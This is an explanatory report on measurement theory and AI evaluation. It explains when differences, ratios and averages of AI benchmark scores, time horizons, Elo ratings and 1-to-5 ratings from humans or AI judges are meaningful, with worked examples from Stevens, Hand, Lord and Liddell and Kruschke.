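# Scale types and AI capability scores: when differences and ratios between scores mean something

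## Scores, capabilities and the four types of scale

A scale of measurement is a rule for assigning numbers to things, and scales differ in how much arithmetic can meaningfully be done with their numbers. The numbers on football shirts identify players, but their sum means nothing. Lengths in metres can be ranked, subtracted and divided. The usual classification comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted scales into nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio types in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). The classification matters for artificial intelligence because developers and outside evaluators publish many kinds of number about AI systems, and people then say that one model is "twice as capable" as another, or that two gains were equal. Such statements have a definite meaning only on some scales.

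In this report, a score is the number a test or procedure assigns to an AI system, and a capability is the ability people take the score to indicate, such as skill at programming.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. How much better is GPT-5? The research organisation METR estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, about 61 times as long. In March 2026 METR made a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, and a full 20% reduction for GPT-5 would still leave a ratio of about 49. Epoch AI, another research organisation, combines results on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, into one number per model, the Epoch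 Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (Epoch AI) put GPT-4 at 125.8 on this index and GPT-5 at 150, which is 19% higher.

When test scores are percentages, the ratio between two models depends on whether one counts right answers or errors. Suppose one model answers 50% of a test's questions correctly and another answers 95%. The second has 1.9 times as many right answers but a tenth as many errors. With Elo ratings, which come from chess, the difference between two ratings gives the expected results. A 400-point lead means the stronger side should win ten times for each loss. Models rated 1,000 and 1,400 are therefore as far apart as models rated 2,000 and 2,400, although the higher rating is 40% above the lower in the first pair and 20% above it in the second.

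All of these figures can be correct at once, but they mislead a reader who takes each one to measure how much more capable the better model is.

### Stevens' four types

Stevens defined measurement very broadly, as assigning numerals to objects by any consistent rule. Types of scale differ in which relations among the objects the numbers represent. Those relations determine which transformations of the numbers are admissible, meaning that they preserve everything the scale represents. For example, converting inches to centimetres preserves all the information about a length.

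| Type | Relation among the things measured | Admissible transformation | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one replacement | Football shirt numbers | Code numbers for model architectures |
| Ordinal | Greater or less | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Place on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Equality of differences | ax + b, with a above 0 | Temperature in Celsius | Ability score from an item response model |
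| Ratio | Equality of ratios | ax, with a above 0 | Length | Training time |

Each scale type in the table needs all the relations required by the types above it, plus one more. An interval scale needs everything an ordinal scale needs and a way to establish equal differences, and a ratio scale needs all four relations. Fewer transformations are permitted further down the table, from almost any at the top to only a change of unit at the bottom. The AI examples follow *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025), which applies Stevens' types to AI.

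The only rule for a nominal scale is that members of the same class get the same number and different classes get different numbers. If a database codes one kind of neural network as 1 and another as 2, swapping the codes loses no information.

An ordinal scale adds order. On the Mohs scale, which runs from 1 for the softest minerals to 10 for the hardest, a mineral that scratches another gets the higher number. The scratch test shows which of two minerals is harder but gives no way to compare gaps in hardness, so any other ten increasing numbers would work equally well. The new numbers can be spaced very differently. For example, *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) replaces 1, 3, 5 and 7 with −5, 5, 289 and 993, which keeps the order intact. Leaderboard positions are also ordinal, since they show that first place is ahead of second but not by how much.

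On an interval scale, differences between values are meaningful. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers use equal expansions of a fluid to mark equal intervals of temperature, but the two scales have different zeros and degrees of different sizes. The conversion, F = (9/5)C + 32, has the form ax + b. Calendar dates are also on an interval scale, since a calendar can count years from any event. Perrier's AI example is a capability score from an item response model, a statistical model that estimates an unobserved ability from a pattern of successes and failures. The ECI is a score of this kind, and its zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI at first placed GPT-5 at 2.7 on the index and now places it at 150, because Epoch changed how it set the scale. With a different zero, the "19% higher" above would be a different percentage for the same two models and the same test results.

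A ratio scale has a fixed zero, so only the unit can be chosen. Multiplying by 2.54 converts a length from inches to centimetres, but adding 10 to every length would break the scale, because the length of two rods laid end to end would no longer equal the sum of their separate lengths. Durations are ratio quantities, but dates are not. A two-hour wait is twice as long as a one-hour wait, whereas the year 2000 is double the year 1000 only because of where our calendar starts. In AI, a model's energy use and its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) are also ratio quantities.

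Stevens also classed counting as a ratio scale, and called it the foremost of them. Suppes and Zinnes give it its own type, the absolute scale, because a count of seven people leaves no unit to choose. This difference matters little for comparing AI scores, since ratios of counts are meaningful on either view.

The scheme gives a practical test for an unfamiliar scale. If the scale still works after one adds a constant to every value, it is not a ratio scale. If it still works after one squares or cubes the values, it is not an interval scale either. If it still works no matter which two values one swaps, it is a nominal scale. Stevens also used the scheme to derive rules about which statistics suit which scale, and those rules remain in dispute.

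### Meaningful statements

The scheme yields a criterion for judging numerical statements. Suppes and Zinnes call such a statement meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of its numbers. The idea is that a fact about the world should not depend on an arbitrary choice of zero or unit.

Someone might say that 20 degrees is twice as hot as 10 degrees, or that a rise from 20 to 40 degrees is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20.

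| | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First temperature | 10 | 50 | 283.15 |
| Second temperature | 20 | 68 | 293.15 |
| Third temperature | 40 | 104 | 313.15 |
| Second temperature ÷ first | 2 | 1.36 | 1.035 |
| Second rise ÷ first rise | 2 | 2 | 2 |

"Twice as hot" is true of the Celsius numbers and false of the Fahrenheit numbers, though both describe the same two glasses of water. If all we have is an interval scale of temperature, the statement is meaningless in the technical sense. The kelvin scale is a ratio scale because physics fixes its zero at absolute zero. On that scale the statement is meaningful but false, since the warmer glass is only 3.5% hotter. Something twice as hot as water at 10 °C would be at about 293 °C.

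The comparison of the two rises is the same in all three columns because the constants cancel. If every x becomes ax + b, a difference between two values becomes (ax₂ + b) − (ax₁ + b) = a(x₂ − x₁), which no longer contains b. Dividing one such difference by another cancels a as well. Every change that an interval scale allows therefore preserves ratios of differences, but generally not ratios of the values themselves.

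On an ordinal scale, even comparisons of differences are not meaningful. Suppose that three models have the values 10, 20 and 25, and that only their order carries information. The first gap, 10, is twice the second, 5. Cubing is an increasing function, so it is admissible here, and it changes the values to 1,000, 8,000 and 15,625. The gaps are then 7,000 and 7,625, so the second is larger. Both sets of values represent the order equally well, so neither can show whether progress slowed between the second model and the third.

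A false statement can be meaningful. Roberts (1985), in a passage that appears in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement*, gives the example of a man who claims to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo. His claim is false in both kilograms and pounds, so it is meaningful.

The criterion also applies to whole statements and does not ban particular operations. Suppes and Zinnes note that on an interval scale it is meaningless to say that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third day. But it is meaningful to say that the average maximum in January exceeded the average in February, even though averaging also requires addition. The arbitrary constant cancels in the comparison of averages because it appears once on each side, but it does not fully cancel when the sum of two days is compared with one day, because it appears twice on one side and once on the other.

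### The score and the capability

A model that answers 80 questions correctly has answered twice as many as a model that answers 40. This ratio is meaningful because a count of correct answers is a ratio-scale quantity, as is a number of minutes. But we need separate evidence to claim that either one also measures capability on a ratio scale, or even an interval scale.

The claim that a score measures capability can be stronger or weaker. If capability were proportional to the score, doubling the score would double the capability. If capability were a straight-line function of the score with an unknown starting point, we could compare gains in capability but could not speak of doubling. If we know only that capability rises with the score, we can only rank the models, however precisely we counted their correct answers. Proportionality is hard to defend for most tests because a score of zero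 need not mean zero ability. A model that fails every question on a difficult mathematics test may still be able to do a good deal of mathematics. Stevens made a similar point about people when he said that psychologists could usefully assess intelligence without having to define zero intelligence.

The number of right answers on a test is a ratio scale when it is used simply as a count, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of ability. This distinction reconciles two positions in the literature. Stevens listed counts as the leading case of a ratio scale, but *S. S. Stevens Revisited* (Wright, 1997) reproduces a table Stevens published in 1959 that classes raw test scores as ordinal. Wright agrees with the table, arguing that right answers vary in size, as apples do, so a count of them can be no more than ordinal. Ten apples are twice as many as five but not necessarily twice as much fruit.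 Similarly, a model with 80 right answers has twice as many as a model with 40, but the scores may show only that it has more ability, because the extra 40 questions may have been much easier or much harder than the first 40.

Thermometers are a closer parallel. Ratios between the lengths of a mercury column are meaningful, but a column twice as long does not indicate twice the temperature. Equal changes in length may not indicate equal changes in temperature either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Ernst Mach observed in 1896 that different fluids expand at different rates, which are not linear functions of one another. Two thermometers with different fluids can therefore match at freezing and at boiling but differ in between, so that two rises in temperature are equal on one and unequal on the other. Mach concluded that the equality of temperature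 intervals had no settled meaning until people chose a standard fluid. A benchmark is like one of these fluids, and the field has not agreed on a standard benchmark.

The numbers alone therefore don't determine a scale's type. Suppes and Zinnes state that one must also know which relations among the objects the numbers represent. Perrier applies this point to AI by separating an instrument's indication, such as a raw benchmark score, from the measurement outcome, such as an inferred capability. A statistical model connects the two. He also notes that even order is not guaranteed. If one system beats another on some tasks but loses to it on others, which one is more capable depends on the tasks.

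GPT-5's time horizon is about 61 times GPT-4's, or about six doublings. This ratio is meaningful as a comparison of times because it is the same in seconds, minutes or hours. But the time horizons don't establish whether a capability grows with the number of minutes, with the number of doublings, or in some other way that keeps the models in the same order.

### Odds, log-odds and the logistic curve

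Many AI scores are based on p, the probability that a model succeeds in answering a question correctly, finishing a task or winning a comparison. The odds are p/(1 − p), which is the expected number of successes for each failure. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are zero when p is 50%, positive when p is higher and negative when it is lower.

| Probability of success | Odds | Log-odds | Gain on the row above |
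|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.00 | – |
| 73% | 2.7 | 0.99 | 23 points |
| 88% | 7.3 | 1.99 | 15 points |
| 95% | 19.0 | 2.94 | 7 points |

Each row adds roughly 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by roughly e (about 2.7, the base of natural logarithms), but the gain in percentage points shrinks. The logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts a log-odds value x back to a probability. The curve is S-shaped. It is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100% without reaching either, so a perfect score has no finite log-odds. Elo ratings use the same curve in different units, with a 400-point lead equal to a log-odds of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

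If one model improves from 50% to 73% and another from 88% to 95%, the first gain is more than three times the second in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in log-odds (0.99 and 0.95). Both descriptions are correct, but treating either as the size of the gain in capability assumes a particular curve between ability and score. Statisticians call such a curve a link function when it turns the gap between a model's ability and a question's difficulty into a probability of success, and they most often choose the logistic curve.

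## Whether scale type limits the statistics one may use

Stevens's rule for his four scale types was that researchers should use only statistics whose meaning stays the same under every admissible transformation of the data. For nominal data, this leaves counts of cases and the mode, which is the most common value. Ordinal data also permit the median, the middle value when the data are in order. Means and standard deviations need at least an interval scale. Geometric means, which multiply n values together and take the nth root, need a ratio scale. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) recount in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that textbook writers quickly adopted the rule, and many included a chart for looking up the right test for each scale type. Most researchers and students in psychology still learn the rule, according to Williams (2021) in *Levels of measurement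 and statistical analyses*.

The rule has the same basis as the criterion of meaningfulness. If an admissible change of numbers can reverse a conclusion, the conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice. Larroulet Philippi's *On Measurement Scales* (2021) gives an example from the Mohs hardness scale. One group of minerals has the values 2, 3 and 4, and another has 3, 3 and 3, so both average 3. Replacing each value x by 2 to the power x keeps the order of the minerals, but the averages become 9.3 and 8. The medians still match, because the middle mineral in each group has hardness 3 and any such replacement gives both the same new number.

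The rule also applies to benchmark scores, since Stevens' 1959 table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* classifies raw scores as ordinal. Read literally, the rule forbids the common practice of ranking AI models by their average score across several benchmarks.

### Averaging across benchmarks

Suppose that model A scores 50% on one benchmark and 90% on another, while model B scores 68% and 74%.

| Method of averaging | Model A | Model B | Leader |
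|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the percentages | 70 | 71 | B |
| Mean of the log-odds | 1.10 | 0.90 | A |
| Geometric mean of the percentages | 67.1 | 70.9 | B |
| Mean of the squared percentages | 5,300 | 5,050 | A |

All of these calculations are correct. B is 18 points ahead on the first benchmark and A is 16 points ahead on the second, so B has the higher mean score. In log-odds, the 18 points from 50% to 68% come to 0.75 and the 16 points from 74% to 90% come to 1.15, so A has the higher mean log-odds. The median doesn't help, because the usual median of two values is their mean.

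Some comparisons of means hold under every increasing transformation. Larroulet Philippi states the condition, which is a known result in statistics and economics. One group's mean is higher under all such transformations if and only if its distribution "stochastically dominates" the other's. This means that wherever one sets a pass mark, the dominating model has at least as large a share of its scores above the mark as the other model, and for some marks a larger share. If both models have the same number of scores, one can check this by listing each model's scores from lowest to highest and comparing them pair by pair. A model dominates if its score is higher in at least one pair and lower in none. Neither A nor B dominates, because A's lower score is below B's lower score (50 against 68) but its higher score is above B's (90 against 74).

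Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, uses a transformation that helps explain why the condition is so strict. The transformation gives every score below a threshold one number and every score above it a larger number, so a model's mean depends only on the share of its scores above the threshold. With the threshold at 60%, B has two scores above it and A has one, so B has the higher mean. With the threshold at 80%, A has one and B has none, so A has the higher mean. This is a step function, not a strictly increasing one, but a very steep increasing curve gives the same two results.

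The condition assumes that the same transformation applies to both benchmarks. Suppose model C scores 76% on the first benchmark and 70% on the second, while B scores 68% and 74%. C dominates B because C's higher score is above B's higher score, and C's lower score is above B's lower score. But B is better on the second benchmark, and if a point there represents ten times as much ability as a point on the first, B has the higher mean after rescaling. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so there is seldom reason to assume that they share a scale. If each can have its own increasing transformation, the order of the means is guaranteed to stay the same only when one model scores at least as high as the other on every benchmark, and higher on at least one.

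### Lord's football numbers

The most famous attack on Stevens' rule is a two-page story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). In it, a professor loves computing the means of his students' grades but believes the grades are only ordinal, and he feels so guilty that he retires early. As a leaving present, the university gives him a vending machine and a large stock of two-digit cloth numbers to sell to its football teams. He shuffles the numbers and sells some to the sophomores (second-year students) and then to the freshmen (first-years). The freshmen soon complain that the sophomores are laughing at them for having such low numbers.

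The professor asks a statistician whether this could be chance. The statistician compares the mean of the freshmen's numbers with the mean of the whole stock. He applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a value can fall far from the mean whatever the shape of the distribution, and finds that a mean this low would very rarely occur by chance. The professor objects that averaging football numbers is not allowed because they are nominal. The statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from" and challenges him to draw new samples from the machine. The professor draws many, and only two have a mean as low as the freshmen's. He concludes that someone tampered with the machine, gives the freshmen new numbers and comes out of retirement.

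Opponents of Stevens' rule have cited the story ever since as a counterexample, because a forbidden calculation on nominal data led to a sensible conclusion. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, argue that it is not one. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, but the professor's conclusion is about the machine. The mean of the numbers in the machine measures its bias towards low numbers, and this bias has an interval scale. For example, drawing alternately from two machines gives a bias exactly halfway between theirs. The test detects only this kind of bias. If the sophomores had removed all the numbers from 1 to 30 and from 70 to 99, the expected mean would have stayed the same and the test would probably have found nothing.

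This reply seems right, and the story then illustrates that numbers alone don't determine a scale's type. A significance test on benchmark results can show that a new model's mean score is higher than an old model's by more than chance would explain. That conclusion is sound for scores on those benchmarks, but it doesn't follow that the new model has more ability on average, because another equally good way of numbering ability might put the old model ahead.

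Lord conceded much of this himself. According to Zand Scholten and Borsboom, he wrote in a 1954 follow-up that a researcher who wants an unambiguous conclusion about a merely ordinal property should use nonparametric statistics, many of which rely only on order. By 2009, they could find only three citations of that follow-up. Zand Scholten and Borsboom accept Lord's point that nobody should apply Stevens' rules mindlessly. They also accept that researchers can almost never establish a scale type for certain, and that psychology would stop if it waited for proof. They ask instead that researchers commit to a scale type, give plausible arguments for it and check that their conclusions don't depend on the particular numbers chosen.

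### Objections from data analysis

Velleman and Wilkinson object mainly to using the four types to decide in advance which calculations a researcher may do. They describe a reception where guests received raffle tickets numbered in order of arrival, and the winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her own ticket to see whether she had won, treating the number as a label. She then looked around and said there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, treating it as a count. One of the authors, who held ticket 56, realised he had arrived too early to win, treating it as a position in an order. All three uses were correct, so in their view the scale type depends on the question and on what else one knows about the numbers.

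They also argue that many kinds of data don't fit the scheme. Percentages are an important example for AI. Because they stop at 0 and 100, one cannot freely add a constant to them as one can to values on an interval scale. Yet they seem to carry more information than a ranking.

The same is true of measurements that are only approximately on an interval scale. Velleman and Wilkinson cite the statistician John Tukey, who considered instruments whose calibration errors vary along the scale. Equal differences between readings on such an instrument do not correspond to exactly equal differences in the quantity measured, so under the rule the readings count only as ordinal data. When the errors are small, treating the readings as ordinal discards much of their information. It even rules out testing whether one group of measurements varies more than another.

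Some statistics don't fit Stevens' scheme either. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. With no trimming it is the ordinary mean, which needs an interval scale, and with nearly half the values cut from each end it becomes the median, which needs only an ordinal scale. The scheme gives no scale type for the trimmed means in between, although they often work well on real data.

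Their main argument, though, is that scientists have long used statistics that the scale-type rules forbid and obtained useful results. Stevens admitted in 1951 that most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal and that, strictly, means and standard deviations ought not to be used with them. He still gave the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often proved fruitful. Velleman and Wilkinson accept that scale types can help expose nonsense, but they want researchers to explore the data freely, reach a conclusion, and only then ask whether the data can reasonably support the kind of scale that the conclusion requires.

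### Valid tests and invalid conclusions

Hand agrees that exploration should be free, but he distinguishes it from testing a claim. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means, makes assumptions about how the numbers are distributed but not about what they represent, so it can be valid even if the numbers are meaningless. The result holds for the numbers that someone assigned, and other numbers that represent the same property equally well may give the opposite result. Following Adams, Fagot and Robinson (1965), he concludes that a statistic is neither legitimate nor illegitimate by itself, so one should judge the whole statement that uses it.

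One disputed case concerns speed and duration. Velleman and Wilkinson cite a 1961 argument that both are valid interval scales yet can give different statistical results. Suppose that two groups of two cars each drive 100 km. In the first group, one car takes one hour and the other takes four. In the second group, both cars take two hours.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean duration | 2.5 hours | 2 hours |
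| Mean speed | 62.5 km/h | 50 km/h |

The first group takes longer on average and is also faster on average. Hand answers that speed and duration are different properties, so the two results don't contradict each other if one wants to know about either property itself. But if someone uses both as signs of a third property, such as driving skill, each may be only ordinally related to it, and neither average settles which group has more of it. The same is true of percentages and log-odds as signs of how capable models A and B are.

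The right average sometimes depends on its purpose. Hand describes an experiment on how two diets affect the weight of calves. A statistician might want to take logarithms of the weights, which often makes data easier to analyse, but the arithmetic mean of the weights is the right average because "the farmers are not being paid by the log(kg)". Similarly, a company might plan to give a model equal numbers of tasks like those in the two benchmarks. If the benchmark results carry over, B will complete 71 tasks in every 100 and A will complete 70. The plain mean is the right statistic for this company, whatever the scale type of ability, because the company cares about completed tasks.

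Hand also explains that the two sides often misunderstand each other because they hold different theories of measurement. In the representational theory, numbers stand for relations among objects, and a conclusion must hold for every set of numbers that represents those relations. In the operational theory, the measuring procedure defines the property, so "ability on this benchmark" means whatever the benchmark produces, and averaging it is legitimate. But the operational theory gives no grounds for inferring a more general capability from a benchmark average. People who quote such averages usually want to make that inference, and for that they need the representational argument.

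### The same dispute in computing

Computer scientists have had a similar dispute about how to evaluate search engines. One common metric, reciprocal rank, gives a search engine 1 if the first relevant result is listed first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Dropping from first place to second lowers the score by half a point, as much as dropping from second place to finding nothing relevant. Researchers usually average these scores over many queries.

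In 2021, Marco Ferrante, Nicola Ferro and Norbert Fuhr argued in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* that the popular metrics are not interval scales, so comparisons of their means are not meaningful. They proposed spacing each metric's possible values equally, and reported that this changed both the order of average scores and the results of significance tests. The order can change if, for example, one engine puts the first relevant result in first place for one query and tenth place for another, while a second engine puts it in second place both times. The first engine has the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.55 against 0.50), but the second has the better average position (2 against 5.5).

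Alistair Moffat replied in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) that a metric represents how useful a list of results is to a user. On this view, unequal gaps between scores are legitimate if there is a reason for them outside the metric, and making the gaps equal may remove meaning. Tetsuya Sakai had already objected in *On Fuhr's Guideline for IR Evaluation* (2020) to treating Fuhr's earlier warnings about evaluation practices as absolute rules for authors and reviewers.

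Moffat's argument is the stronger one when evidence about users supports the gaps between scores. If a result in second place is worth half as much to a user as one in first place, mean reciprocal rank measures average usefulness. But the argument doesn't justify a metric whose gaps have no such support, and assuming equal spacing also needs a reason.

An older argument about computer speeds has a clearer answer. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), Philip Fleming and John Wallace warned against taking the arithmetic mean of normalised benchmark results, which are running times divided by those of a reference machine. Suppose machine X runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds, while machine Y takes 20 seconds for each.

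| Reference machine | Y's normalised times | X's normalised times | Arithmetic means (Y, X) | Geometric means (Y, X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1.25, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Y | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 2 | 1, 1.25 | 1, 1 |

By the arithmetic mean, machine Y is 25% slower than X when X is the reference, and X is 25% slower than Y when Y is the reference. The geometric mean gives a tie with either reference. Changing the reference machine multiplies all the times for a given program by the same constant, which is a change of unit for that program. The ratio of two geometric means stays the same even if each program's unit changes by a different factor.

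Fleming and Wallace's recommendation therefore solves the problem of arbitrary reference machines, but it doesn't show which machine will finish a particular workload first. Running each program once takes 50 seconds on X and 40 on Y. The same arithmetic applies when people divide AI scores by a human baseline or an older model's score before averaging them.

### Scales between ordinal and interval

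People often know something about the gaps between values on an ordinal scale, though both defenders and critics of the strict rule tend to treat those gaps as completely unknown. Hand quotes Abelson and Tukey's 1959 remark that researchers without full metric information usually still have more than a ranking. They may know that one difference is larger than another without knowing how much larger.

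Knowledge of this kind can settle whether model A or model B has the higher average ability. B leads on the first benchmark, 68% to 50%, and A leads on the second, 90% to 74%. A has the higher average if its lead represents more ability than B's, and B has the higher average if A's lead represents less. It is enough to know which lead represents more ability, without measuring either.

Rough limits on how much ability a point represents can also be enough to compare means. Suppose model D scores 52% and 60% on the same two benchmarks. Neither A nor D dominates, because D is 2 points ahead on the first benchmark and A is 30 points ahead on the second. A strict reading of the rule therefore forbids any conclusion from their means. But D could have the higher average ability only if a point in its 2-point lead represented, on average, more than 15 times as much ability as a point in A's 30-point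 lead. If there is good reason to think that no point represents more than three times as much ability as another, we can conclude that A has the higher average ability.

Larroulet Philippi describes a type of scale between ordinal and interval, which he calls "ordinal*". Its admissible transformations are the increasing ones that never become steeper as the score rises, so a point high on the scale may represent less of the property than a point lower down, but never more. Comparisons of means then need only a weaker condition, second-order stochastic dominance. If both benchmarks shared a scale of this type, B would always beat A, because B's lead is larger in points and lies lower on the scale. The opposite assumption, that points become harder to gain towards the top, doesn't by itself determine which of them wins. For A to catch up, a point in its lead would have to represent at least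 1.125 times as much ability as a point in B's. In log-odds, it represents about 1.7 times as much.

He also argues more generally from what researchers believe about the gaps. If they are certain that the gaps are equal, they have an interval scale and can trust a comparison of means. The rule for ordinal scales implies that a difference in means is no evidence about which group has more of the property. In a standard model of belief, that makes sense only if researchers are certain that the gaps are wildly unequal. Few researchers are certain of either, so he regards ordinal and interval scales as two ends of a continuum, with most real scales in between.

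A defender of the rule could reply that researchers call a scale ordinal because they don't know the sizes of its gaps, not because they believe the gaps are extreme. *On Measurement Scales* answers in a note that complete ignorance is also an extreme, because a researcher who knows anything about which gaps are plausible is not completely ignorant. Even the Mohs scale, the textbook example of an ordinal scale, may not be ordinal in this sense. Mohs thought its gaps were fairly similar, except for the last, between 9 and 10, and later physical measurements largely proved him right.

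On this middle position, comparisons of averages can be more or less trustworthy, and Hand describes a way to test them. His example is a clinical trial that rated patients' responses as none, mild, moderate or severe. One can fix the two extremes at 0 and 1, try every pair of values between them that keeps mild below moderate, and see whether the conclusion changes. The same check would work for ratings that people or AI judges give on a short scale. For benchmark averages, one can try a range of plausible curves relating score to ability. A large lead will often remain under all of them, but B's one-point lead over A disappears once the upper step counts for slightly more than the lower one.

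The range of plausible curves has to come from evidence about the ability itself. Individual Psychometrics' *Variable Scale Types*, a textbook chapter on psychological assessment, accepts that some ordinal scales are more like interval scales than others, and that item response models can turn many answers into an approximately interval score, but only if the underlying attribute has an interval structure. The author assumes that most psychological scales are close enough to interval scales, but calls this assumption "an act of faith" that may often be misplaced.

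## Ratings on a 1-to-5 scale and numeric scores from AI judges

Many tasks for AI systems, such as explaining a contract or drafting a letter of complaint, have no single right answer. To score them, evaluators ask people to put each response in one of a few ordered categories, often numbered from 1 to 5. Psychologists call this kind of question a Likert item, after Rensis Likert, who introduced the format in 1932. Evaluators now often use an AI judge instead of people. An AI judge is a language model that grades the outputs of other models.

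*FinTrace* (2026), which tests how well AI systems use software tools in financial work, follows a typical procedure. People and an AI judge rated work from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the task, its logical progression and the quality of its final answer. Agreement among the people was 0.98 for logical progression but only 0.57 for the final answer on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge's agreement with the human consensus was between 0.63 and 0.86 on quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic counts a two-step disagreement as four times as bad as a one-step disagreement, so even this check on the judge assumes that the steps on the scale are equal.

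Averaging the ratings also assumes that they are equally spaced. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, explain why this may be wrong. In a respondent's mind, "completely disagree" may be much closer to "moderately disagree" than "moderately disagree" is to "moderately agree", although their labels 1, 2 and 3 are equally spaced.

### How relabelling changes the leader

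Suppose half of model A's responses get a 1 and half get a 5, while all of model B's get a 3. Both models average 3. Only the order of the categories is certain, so other numbers in the same order would represent the same judgements.

| Labels for the five categories | Mean for A | Mean for B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 4 | 3 | A |
| −1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 3 | B |

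The second row treats an excellent response as far better than a good one, and the third treats a terrible response as far worse than a poor one. A novelist who wants ideas and can throw away the bad ones may prefer A, but a company that sends the responses to customers without reading them first will probably prefer B.

A tie is the most fragile result, because almost any change in the labels breaks it. To show how fragile other results are, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure how far a set of labels departs from equal steps. They divide the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring labels by the largest value it could have. The result is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. Both relabellings in the table score 0.33. If 60% of B's ratings were 4s and the rest 3s, B would lead by 3.6 to 3, and A could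 tie with B only under labels that score at least 0.21, such as 1, 1.7, 2.4, 3.4 and 5.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also ran experiments on how people use response scales, and found that most departures from equal steps were small. They then reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimated effects. For about 25% of the estimates, at least one plausible relabelling reversed the sign, and the share rose to about 60% when they allowed every increasing relabelling. Roughly 95% of the estimates that were significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level whatever the labels. But the relative sizes of effects, such as how much income would make up for unemployment, varied substantially even under plausible relabellings. The surveys asked people about their own lives, so the percentages may not carry over to ratings of AI responses. Still, the results suggest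 that "A's ratings are higher than B's" is usually a safer claim than "A improved twice as much as B".

### The ordered-probit model

Statisticians have an alternative to averaging the labels, the ordered-probit model, which estimates the steps from the data.

The model first assumes that each response has a position on a continuous scale of quality that nobody observes directly. For each AI system, these positions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Cut-points then divide the scale into categories. Five categories need four cut-points, and a rater gives a 3 when the quality of a response, as the rater perceives it, falls between the second and the third. The probability of a category is the area under the bell curve between its two cut-points:

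P(category k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ)

Here τₖ is the upper cut-point of category k, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The lowest category has no lower cut-point, and the highest has no upper one. In Bürkner and Vuorre's example, the mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and one category has cut-points at −1 and 1. About 84% of the curve lies below 1 and 16% lies below −1, so the category has a probability of about 68%.

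Finally, software estimates the cut-points and means that best fit how often raters chose each category. The zero and the unit of the quality scale are arbitrary, so the analyst fixes them, for instance by setting one system's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. If the assumptions are right, the estimated means are on an interval scale.

With cut-points at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, equal improvements in quality change the average rating by very different amounts.

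| Mean quality | Share of 5s | Average rating | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 3.00 | – |
| 1 | 31% | 3.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 69% | 4.62 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 93% | 4.93 | 0.31 |

In this model, quality rises by the same amount each time, but the average rating rises by less and less because more responses already have the top rating. Someone who saw only the average ratings would think that progress was slowing down.

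### False alarms, misses and inversions

The best-known case against averaging ratings is Liddell and Kruschke's *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018). By "metric" they mean methods, such as the t-test, that treat the labels as equally spaced quantities. They searched three leading psychology journals for articles mentioning Likert data, and every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric method. According to the teaching slides *Ordinal Models*, there were 68 such articles.

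Liddell and Kruschke show that metric methods can find a difference in means where none exists (a false alarm), fail to find a real one (a miss) or put two groups in the wrong order (an inversion). All three errors can happen when groups differ in how much their responses vary. The four systems below have the same cut-points as before.

| System | Mean quality | Standard deviation of quality | Average rating |
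|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.0 | 1 | 3.93 |
| X | 1.0 | 3 | 3.49 |
| Y | 2.0 | 3 | 3.93 |
| Z | 1.5 | 3 | 3.72 |

W and X have the same mean quality, but W's average rating is 0.44 higher. Y is better than W but has the same average rating, and Z is better than W but has a lower one. This happens because ratings stop at 5. An erratic system such as Z produces some responses far above the highest cut-point, and these get the same 5 as a response just above it, while its bad responses can still get much lower ratings. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the averages in the table are already exact. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several different rating questions doesn't solve the problem either.

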